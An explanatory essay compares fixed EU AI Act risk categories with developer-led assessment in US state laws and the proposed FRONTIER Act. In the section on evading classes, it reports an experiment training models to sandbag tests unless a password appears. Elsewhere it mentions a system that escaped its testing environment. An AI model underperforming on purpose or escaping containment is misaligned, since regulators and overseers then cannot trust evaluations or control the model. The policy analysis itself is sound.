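# AI risk regulation between fixed government categories and developer self-assessment

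## Fixed risk categories, developer-led assessment and the options between them

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence sets a developer's legal duties according to the harm its systems could do. Existing laws differ in who judges how dangerous a system is. A legislature can define classes of systems in advance and attach duties to each. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A legislature can also leave the judgement to the company that builds the system and require only that it show its reasoning, as California and New York have done.

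In the AI Act, as in most regulation, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. There are records for estimating both for bridges and drugs, but hardly any for many of the harms people fear from AI. Estimates of those harms therefore depend unusually heavily on judgement, so it matters a good deal who makes them.

### Fixed categories in the EU AI Act

A fixed risk category is a class of AI systems that the law defines in advance and subjects to the same duties, whatever the risk of the individual system. The AI Act has four levels. The highest covers practices that the Act bans as an unacceptable risk, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly for it in unrelated settings. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must, among other things, run a risk management system, govern their training data,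 keep logs and make human oversight possible. For limited-risk systems, such as customer-service chatbots, the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, including spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act sets no specific requirements for them.

The Act classes a system as high-risk mostly because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration, with particular uses under each. AI built into products such as medical devices enters the class separately, through existing product-safety law. The duties attach to a hiring tool without anyone first estimating how likely it is to wrong an applicant. The developer makes that estimate afterwards, within the risk management system it must then run, to reduce the risk and not to decide whether the system is high-risk, which the list has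 in most cases already settled.

The main arguments for fixed categories are predictability and equal treatment. A start-up planning a hiring tool can read the list before writing any code and know roughly what compliance will cost. Its competitors face the same duties, so no company gains an advantage by judging the risks less strictly. Job applicants get the same protection whichever vendor the employer chooses. Fixed categories are also easier to enforce, because an authority with a small staff can concentrate on the listed uses and doesn't first have to win an argument with each company about how likely harm is.

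The main objection to a closed list is that it reflects the typical risk of a use and can misjudge the risk of a particular system. A tool that finds duplicate entries in a dataset or polishes the language of a document can fall under Annex III simply because someone uses it in a listed area. The Act exempts such minor tools, but the developer has to claim the exemption and document the claim. The list can also understate risk. Health software that falls outside both the legal definition of a medical device and the listed uses may still affect patients' bodies and minds, yet it is placed in a class with almost no duties. The high-risk class carries far more duties than the one below it, and a small difference in legal description can decide which of the two a system falls into. The Act also leaves out some of the most dangerous uses. It does not apply to military AI, and it leaves cars, aircraft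 and ships largely to their own safety laws.

A related complaint is that the list rests on thin evidence. The Act sets criteria that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must weigh before adding a use to Annex III, but neither the Act nor its accompanying documents explain how anyone applied those criteria to the uses already there. When it proposed the law, the Commission conceded that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation that used closed questions with suggested answers. In some areas the proposal departed from what most respondents had said. During later negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states' governments proposed further bans and high-risk areas, again with little or no published justification. The drafters also did not weigh benefits separately against risks. The Act includes the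 magnitude of a system's benefit as one of many factors the Commission considers when amending the list, whereas EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefit outweighs it.

The criticism of closed categories seems the stronger of the two, because any list of uses will include some harmless ones and omit some harmful ones, however good the evidence. The criticism about evidence is accurate but proves less, because if data on harm are scarce, a company assessing its own product lacks them too. Part of the list was also never based on statistics. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and violations of rights are hard to rank from trivial to serious. A parliament that bans social scoring is deciding what governments and companies may do to people, and it would be odd to demand an accident rate first. Data would help, however,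 with choices such as listing one kind of credit software and not another, and the drafters offered little to support those.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, are the one exception to the Act's pattern of listing uses, because they have no single use to list. Developers of the largest models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, must themselves assess and reduce what the Act calls "systemic" risks. This part of the European law is much closer to the American approach.

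### Developer-led assessment in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

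SB 53 prescribes the topics a company's framework must cover and leaves the content to the company. The topics include the thresholds at which the company would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, its cybersecurity, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. One developer might set its threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, while another might set it only at a model that would help a trained expert. SB 53 allows both, although the two thresholds will involve different tests and may result in different models reaching the public. A company can also revise its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

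California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as departing from the framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to bring it broadly into line with California's law. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and lets them choose the thresholds and tests. Both laws largely fit developer-led assessment, in which the developer chooses the risks, thresholds and tests and judges the results, although the legislatures chose the broad kind of risk that the framework must address.

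The best argument for developer-led assessment is technical knowledge. The developer has the model months before anyone else. It knows what went into the training data and which safeguards failed in early versions, and it employs many of the people who know how to test such systems. A civil servant who had to write a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge would probably end up asking those same people. The other argument is speed, because a company that discovers an unforeseen danger can revise its framework in an afternoon, while legislation takes longer to change. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add a chapter after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

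An obvious objection to developer-led assessment is that companies are grading their own work. The developer chooses the tests, sets the passing threshold and judges the results, and it loses money if it decides against release. A team acting in good faith but under pressure to ship can choose the easier of two defensible tests, or read an ambiguous result generously, and still believe it has been careful. Much of any harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

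The state laws address part of this. Publication lets outsiders read a framework and complain about it, the ban on misleading statements gives the complaint some legal weight, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers. But because the laws hold a company to its own promises, a precise and demanding framework exposes it to more liability than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A developer that promises to halt deployment at a stated test score can be in breach the day it crosses that score, while a competitor that promises to "consider appropriate measures" will hardly ever be in breach. Reputation and the competition for safety-minded staff may encourage stricter frameworks, though it is hard to know how strongly. Neither law gives anyone outside the company the duty to say that a framework, honestly followed, is still not good enough.

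### Five decisions inside a risk assessment

Arguments about the two approaches often treat "assessing risk" as one job that either the state or the company must do. It is more useful to break it into five decisions:

- which systems the law covers;
- how much risk is acceptable;
- how to measure the risk;
- who checks the work;
- what follows from the result.

The two decisions call for different skills. Measuring whether a model can help build a weapon is a technical problem. But expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to decide how large a chance of mass death is tolerable in exchange for cheaper software, because that is a moral and political question. The table shows who makes each decision at either end of the range.

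| Decision | Fixed categories (AI Act, high-risk uses) | Developer-led assessment (SB 53, RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the law covers | Legislature, by listed use | Legislature, by training compute and revenue |
| How much risk is acceptable | Legislature, by sorting uses into levels; the developer judges what risk remains | Developer, through its own thresholds |
| How to measure the risk | Legislature for the class as a whole; developer for the individual system | Developer |
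| Who checks the work | Developer for most listed uses, an outside body for some; authorities afterwards | Developer; the state can sue over broken promises |
| What follows | Legislature: a ban, a set of duties or neither | Developer decides on release; the state penalises breaches |

Both the American and European approaches combine fixed government rules with developer self-assessment. American legislatures decide which companies the law covers, using a numerical threshold as fixed as any category in Annex III. In Europe, the developer of a high-risk hiring tool usually checks its own conformity with the AI Act, without an outside inspection before the product goes on sale. The complaint that companies grade their own work therefore also applies to a fair part of the Act. However, the European developer cannot decide that hiring tools in general are harmless.

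The split also shows that the two camps are often addressing different questions. Predictability matters most for coverage and consequences, because companies need to know these when they plan a product. The argument from technical knowledge is about measurement, and it doesn't justify letting the developer decide how much risk the public should bear. The worry about self-grading applies mainly to checking the results and choosing the pass mark. These points could all be correct. One could hold that a legislature should decide which systems are covered and how safe they must be, that developers should design the tests, and that someone else should check the results.

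A hybrid is any design that divides the five decisions differently from both columns. A law might keep a list of high-risk uses but let a developer argue that its own system should not count as high-risk. It might leave the tests to the developer and have a regulator approve the method, or accept the developer's framework and have auditors or a licensed verifier examine it.

### Two older ideas about shared regulation

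Designs of this sort are older than the debate about AI. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gave an influential account of one called enforced self-regulation, developing a proposal Braithwaite had made a decade earlier. The government requires each company to write rules suited to its own plant and circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and public-interest groups can comment. A compliance group inside the company then does most of the inspecting. The head of that group must tell the agency if management overrules him or her, and the agency audits the group's work to check that it is more than a formality. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, like breaking any other regulation.

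This approach allows rules to be precise without being uniform. A company knows its own processes, so it can write rules that a general statute could not contain, and it can change them faster. Braithwaite acknowledged that an agency would have to read and approve a great many rulebooks, that companies would try to write rules that suit them, and that a compliance group on the company's payroll might never be fully independent. The first problem is smaller for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies would have to submit a rulebook, but the other two apply in full.

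Under SB 53, companies write rules and the state punishes breaches of them, as in enforced self-regulation. But SB 53 omits the middle step of that model, in which an agency can refuse a company's rules, so the state enforces whatever the company was willing to promise.

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the public policy scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, supplied the other idea. They asked at what stage of a company's activity the state should intervene. The state can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can prescribe a result, such as a maximum amount of soot, and let the company decide how to achieve it. Under the third option, management-based regulation, the state intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the company to study its own hazards, draw up measures against them and keep records of what it did. Their examples included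 food safety, where processors must identify and monitor each point in production at which contamination could occur, and the prevention of accidents at chemical plants.

They set out when each approach makes sense. The state can prescribe a technology if companies are much alike, and it should prescribe results if it can measure them cheaply. Management-based rules suit cases where companies differ and results are hard to observe, because the regulator then knows neither what to order nor what to measure. Results are clearly hard to observe for catastrophic risk from AI. A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work, just as a chemical plant can run badly for years before it explodes. It is less clear that AI companies differ enough to meet the other condition. The leading developers build broadly similar models by similar methods, which suggests that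 common tests might be feasible sooner than supporters of developer-led assessment assume.

When management-based regulation fails, it is typically because companies produce the paperwork and carry on as before. To prevent this, somebody outside the company has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer observed that the government could require a plan alone, a plan and its implementation, or a plan that it or an outside certifier has reviewed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a plan and its implementation but not the review, which current American proposals would add.

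### The FRONTIER Act

One such proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties. All developers of frontier models would publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. Large developers would also publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least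 $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) the verifier would judge whether their safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and states could no longer impose new duties on the same subjects. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The advocacy group ARI, in its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the override of state law and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. By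 early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to two House committees. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

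## How a system's risk class can be contested or changed

Laws that sort AI systems by a list of risky uses usually include a way to correct the list's mistakes. Sometimes the developer can exempt its own product, and sometimes it has to persuade an official. The official may also act without being asked, and a legislature can let an agency rewrite the list. These procedures differ mainly in who starts them, what that party has to show and who decides.

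### Self-exemption under the AI Act

Article 6(3) of the AI Act allows a developer to take a system out of the high-risk class even though Annex III lists its use. The developer both starts the process and makes the decision. It has to show that the system is meant to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
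- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

The reasoning is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work.

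The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of these conditions and works through many individual products. For example, it classifies two recruitment tools differently. One compares each CV with the job description and past hiring data, then gives recruiters a score for every applicant and a list of the top five. The other extracts the information in each CV, puts it into a common format and stores it in a database that recruiters can search.

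The ranking tool meets none of the four conditions. Ranking involves a value judgement, so the task is not narrowly procedural. The tool runs before any recruiter has finished assessing the applicants, so it is neither improving finished work nor checking past decisions. A score for a particular applicant is already an assessment, so the tool does more than prepare for one. Profiling would exclude the tool even if it met one of the conditions. A developer cannot lower a system's class simply by requiring a person to review the output, so the tool's class stays the same even if recruiters are free to ignore the ranking.

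The formatting tool qualifies for the exemption because it arranges information without evaluating it. It could easily lose that exemption, because a version that marks some CVs as more useful than others, or hides some from recruiters, would influence who gets an interview and become high-risk. The Commission applies the same reasoning in its other hiring examples.

| Hiring tool | Class | Reason |
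|---|---|---|
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Confirms a fact and does nothing else |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Runs background checks and produces a risk score | High-risk | Profiles applicants |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in finished decisions |
| Looks for inconsistent decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal traits | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |

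On the Commission's reading, the test depends entirely on what the system does. A developer whose system meets none of the four conditions cannot get an exemption by proving that it is safe, and one whose system meets a condition can get the exemption even if some risk remains. A ranking tool with years of clean results would stay in the high-risk class. A formatting tool might well be exempt even if it regularly misread foreign degrees and so kept their holders out of a recruiter's search results. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the article more loosely, as calling for an assessment of the risk in the concrete application, with the four conditions as signs that the risk is low.

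The looser reading better answers the complaint that a list misjudges individual systems. Gikay (2024) makes that complaint in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* and would replace the Act's categories with a general principle applied in context. But assessing actual risk requires a method, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU has never published one for calculating risk under the Act. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever way of combining probability and severity puts its product in a lower class. The Commission's narrow reading leaves less room for this, because an inspector can usually see whether a tool ranks people, whereas a claim that the ranking does little harm could take months to check. For an exemption that developers grant themselves, the narrow reading seems safer, even if it means some unnecessary paperwork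 for good ranking tools.

The developer must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and enter the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both duties but simplified the database entry. National market surveillance authorities can later re-examine the classification under Article 80 of the AI Act and order the developer to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. A rejected applicant has no formal part in the classification, but anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the authority.

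None of this has been properly tested yet, because the rules for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission released its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after missing an initial February deadline, Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). It later extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

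### Presumption and designation for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the Act uses a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party proves otherwise. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

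A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, it can include arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Unless the Commission accepts them, the model stays in the class and the developer remains bound by the duties that come with it. By contrast, a developer that exempts a hiring tool on weak grounds is free of the high-risk duties until an authority notices.

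A model that used a great deal of computing inefficiently and performs far below the leading models could plausibly qualify for an exception. Such cases should become more common because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations was close to the most advanced in 2023 and is well behind now, but being overtaken has not made it less capable of harm. The Commission would do better to judge a model by what it could help someone do than by its rank, and the wording of Article 52 allows this because it refers to systemic risks.

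The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It has to justify the designation using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also cover reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

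The compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate models would each be much weaker alone. A threshold alone would encourage developers to stop just below it, and designation alone would leave the Commission to build a separate case against every large model. Together, they put the burden of proof on the developer above 10^25 and on the Commission below it. The weak point is that a developer below the threshold can easily persuade itself that it has nothing to report, so the Commission may learn how capable the model is only after many people are using it.

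### Asking an official for a ruling

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, an operator can get a government ruling in advance on whether its system is "high-impact" and therefore subject to extra duties. A high-impact system operates in a listed area, such as energy, health care, hiring or loan screening, and can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The operator must review for itself whether its system qualifies. If it is unsure, it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer, and the minister can consult a committee of experts before replying.

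A Korean company with a ranking tool would start the process by describing the product to the ministry, and the minister would decide its risk class. This helps developers who are unsure of the class and customers who want more than the vendor's word. It also lets the ministry see borderline products early, and its decisions could become precedent if it published them.

The procedure is less good at finding companies that have misjudged their own systems. Asking is voluntary, and a company that suspects the answer will be yes has a reason not to ask. The penalties add little pressure, because the Act's administrative fines go up to only 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. The minister can investigate suspected breaches and order corrections, but only if someone in the ministry notices the product first.

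Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, gives the authority a larger role after a supplier has assessed its own system. The original 2023 text required every supplier to assess its system's risk level before putting it on the market and to keep a record of the assessment. The authority could then reclassify the system after giving notice, and could order an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's effects on people, to help it decide. If the system was found to be high-risk, the supplier had to meet the high-risk duties and could also be penalized if its first assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. The amended version that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies keeps the preliminary self-assessment and the power to reclassify.

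The penalty for an incomplete assessment is the most interesting part of the original bill because it applies to careless work as well as lying. Article 80 of the AI Act limits its fines to developers that misclassified a system to get around the rules, and that intention is hard to prove, whereas a missing page is easier to establish. The drawback is that small companies might start calling everything high-risk to be safe, or hire lawyers to produce a long file for a simple product.

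The Korean and Brazilian designs would work well together. A company unsure of its system's risk class could ask for a ruling, and the authority could reopen the classification if a company never asked. This would still require officials who understand the products, and if the ministry answered requests slowly, companies would have another reason to decide for themselves.

### Changing the list or the threshold

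Exemptions and rulings deal with one system at a time. Correcting a whole class requires changing the law or using a power that the law delegates. Article 7 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lets the Commission add or modify high-risk uses if they fall within the eight areas already in Annex III and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation.

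The Commission has to weigh many factors, including how widely people use the systems, how autonomously the systems act, and whether they have already caused harm or prompted documented complaints. It also considers whether the affected people can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses the systems, and whether anyone can reverse a bad outcome. It then adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

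To add a use to the list, the Commission must show that it is at least as risky as the uses already there, but the drafters gave little guidance on how risky those are. The test may be quite easy to meet, since the least dangerous entry sets the standard, or it may lead to long arguments about which entry that is. Removing a use is harder, because the Commission must find both that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that deleting it would not reduce the overall level of protection. The list is therefore more likely to grow than to shrink, unless the legislature intervenes.

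The European Parliament and Council have already narrowed the high-risk class once, for AI inside regulated products. Such a system can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and in July 2026 they changed that term to exclude systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance. The amendment could take many products out of the class at once, without any developer having to apply for an exemption.

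The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to raise its thresholds by regulation. These are the computing threshold for a frontier model and the revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers have the heavier duties. The bill contains no matching power to lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, determine whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

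Letting an agency narrow its own reach but not widen it makes sense for the money thresholds. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Inflation and industry growth will push more companies over those thresholds, including some that pose no catastrophic risk. There is also a respectable constitutional reason to leave any widening to Congress.

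The argument is weaker for computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The new model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model, which depends on computing alone. The bill requires the Under Secretary to account for efficiency gains and to set each threshold at the level that best separates dangerous models from the rest. If that level is below the current threshold, the Under Secretary must leave the threshold unchanged.

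An Under Secretary who can only raise the computing threshold cannot reverse an increase that goes too far, and so may hesitate to raise it at all, leaving harmless models covered for longer than they should be. It would be better to let the Under Secretary adjust the threshold in both directions, perhaps with a period in which Congress could object. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and can also designate individual models. California was more cautious in SB 53, which has a state department recommend updated definitions each year and leaves the legislature to decide whether to adopt them.

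### Designing a product to stay out of a class

A company can also change its system's risk class without a change in the law, by altering the product or its description of the product. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count a strategy as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, defeats the Act's purpose and saves the company money. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and increase development costs by as much as 17%.

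They found little documentation of such behaviour under the Act, which was still new, so most of their examples are predictions supported by analogies. Chrysler, for instance, designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car under American environmental rules, so that it faced less demanding requirements. This example shows what companies will do when a stricter class would cost them more, but not how often AI developers will do the same.

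One prediction is that companies will put a person between the system and the decision and argue that the system only advises. Another is that they will split a product into parts and wrap the AI in ordinary software so that the whole looks less like AI. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines would block the closest equivalents of these tactics in high-risk classification. Under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and the Commission would judge linked components together if their joint output materially influences a decision, including groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). For example, a developer could not split its ranking tool into a reader, a scorer and a sorter and claim an exemption for each.

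The intended purpose is harder to police because the developer writes it. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to sell education products as general-purpose ones, and others to describe a system's intended uses very narrowly. In hiring, a vendor could sell an office assistant without mentioning recruitment, and an employer could then use it to rank applicants. If that use changes the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, the Act treats the employer as the provider, with a provider's duties. But a small employer may not know that typing an instruction into an office assistant can have this effect, and it cannot examine the model's training data.

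Developers of general-purpose models are most likely to try to get around the computing threshold. A developer can use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well, a technique called distillation, and present the smaller model as below the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble limits this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data as well as the main training run. Developers could also spread training over many devices, which would make the total hard to measure.

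Capability tests can also mislead, because a developer might publish only the tests on which its model looks unimpressive, or train the model to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude models to perform worse on a test unless the prompt contained a password. A developer could use the same method to support its counter-argument under Article 52. The Commission would need its own access to the model to detect this, because the developer's test results would not reveal it.

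### What happened in New York City

New York City provides the best evidence of what companies do when they can decide for themselves whether a law covers them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer using one must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

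The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The law does not apply to an employer that says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. The employer makes that judgement privately and does not have to disclose it.

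For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. The researchers could not tell whether the rest had broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have ignored the law. These cases look the same from outside, so the researchers called the result "null compliance". They could not calculate a compliance rate because nobody knew how many of the 391 employers the law covered.

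Later official findings suggest that at least some of the silence was non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A few borderline cases can't explain a gap that large. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, staff failed to route three-quarters of them correctly.

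Relying on complaints was unlikely to work in New York, because candidates learn about a hiring tool mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it doesn't send one. Employers could also make that decision without leaving any record. Inspectors would be better placed under the AI Act, which requires a developer that exempts its hiring tool to at least keep a written assessment and register the system.

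## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Once a law covers a system and someone has measured its risk, somebody still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and people who accept the same measurement can disagree. Suppose a hospital tests software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and finds that it sends 1 in 2,000 seriously ill patients to the back of the queue. That result looks good if the nurses who now do the sorting make the same mistake once in 500 cases, but poor if a slower version of the software would make it once in 20,000. A patient's family might think that no machine should make the decision at all.

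Some fields set explicit limits on risk. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Governments also accept some deaths in exchange for quicker journeys when they set speed limits, though they rarely say so. AI laws mostly do not specify an acceptable level of risk, and SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer. Legislators and researchers who have tried to define an acceptable level have compared benefits with risks, asked what is reasonable, or proposed a number.

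### Comparing benefits with risks

The FRONTIER Act takes the first approach. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed verifiers would use this benchmark to assess the largest developers, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

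The natural way to apply the definition is to multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails, but it would pass again if its expected benefits doubled. Many people would reject a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, but the definition has no upper limit on risk that would let a verifier fail the model for that reason.

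Comparing totals is also an odd way to judge safeguards. If a $50 million safeguard would halve the 1% chance in the example, it would cut expected losses by $5 billion a year. The developer plainly ought to install it, but the model passes without it. The Under Secretary of Commerce could partly fix this problem when setting the minimum requirements for frameworks.

Benefits are worth counting because imposing some risk on the public is easier to justify for a model that helps researchers find new antibiotics than for one that makes slightly funnier videos. A test based only on danger would treat the two models alike.

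The harder problem is who estimates the benefits. The bill does not list an estimate of benefits among the things a developer's framework or a verifier's report must cover. A verifier would have to accept the developer's own forecast, which is likely to be optimistic, or produce one itself. The bill calls for verifiers with technical qualifications, but someone good at testing whether a model can help build a weapon may know nothing about how the model will affect productivity.

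Two competent assessors with the same test results could easily disagree about whether a model passes. One expects $5 billion a year in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year. That is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, so the model passes. The other counts only $2 billion in benefits, because she thinks most customers would otherwise use a rival model that is nearly as good. She puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 200, an expected loss of $5 billion, so the model fails. Neither has made a mistake, because the definition leaves open whether to count benefits that a rival would have supplied anyway, and a factor of five is a modest disagreement about the probability of something that has never happened.

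Different verifiers could use the bill's single formula to permit very different amounts of risk, although Fathom, an organisation that advocates independent verification, praises the bill for setting "one public standard". ARI argues that the bill leaves companies to do the cost-benefit analysis on a risky model even though they have a strong incentive to release it. It wants Congress and the public to debate whether companies should do this analysis. The verifier would review the developer's safeguards, but the developer would still make the initial decision to release, and the verifier's regular reports could be six months apart.

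### Reasonableness and the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to reduce the system's risks until the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) is "judged to be acceptable". This applies to each hazard and to the system as a whole. The developer must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot design out, and give the system's users the information and training they need. The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify who judges it. The developer judges first because it runs the risk management system, but an authority or a court may later disagree.

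Some lawyers would fill the gap with a principle from safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It requires a company to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose a safeguard would prevent €100,000 of expected harm. If it cost €200,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it cost €5 million, ALARP would let the company refuse it. The principle is designed to favour safety, but there is no exact threshold for what counts as "grossly" more.

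ALARP usually applies only to a middle band of risks. No benefit can justify the risks above that band, and the risks below it are too small to bother with. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has put the top of the band for members of the public at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the bottom at about 1 in a million.

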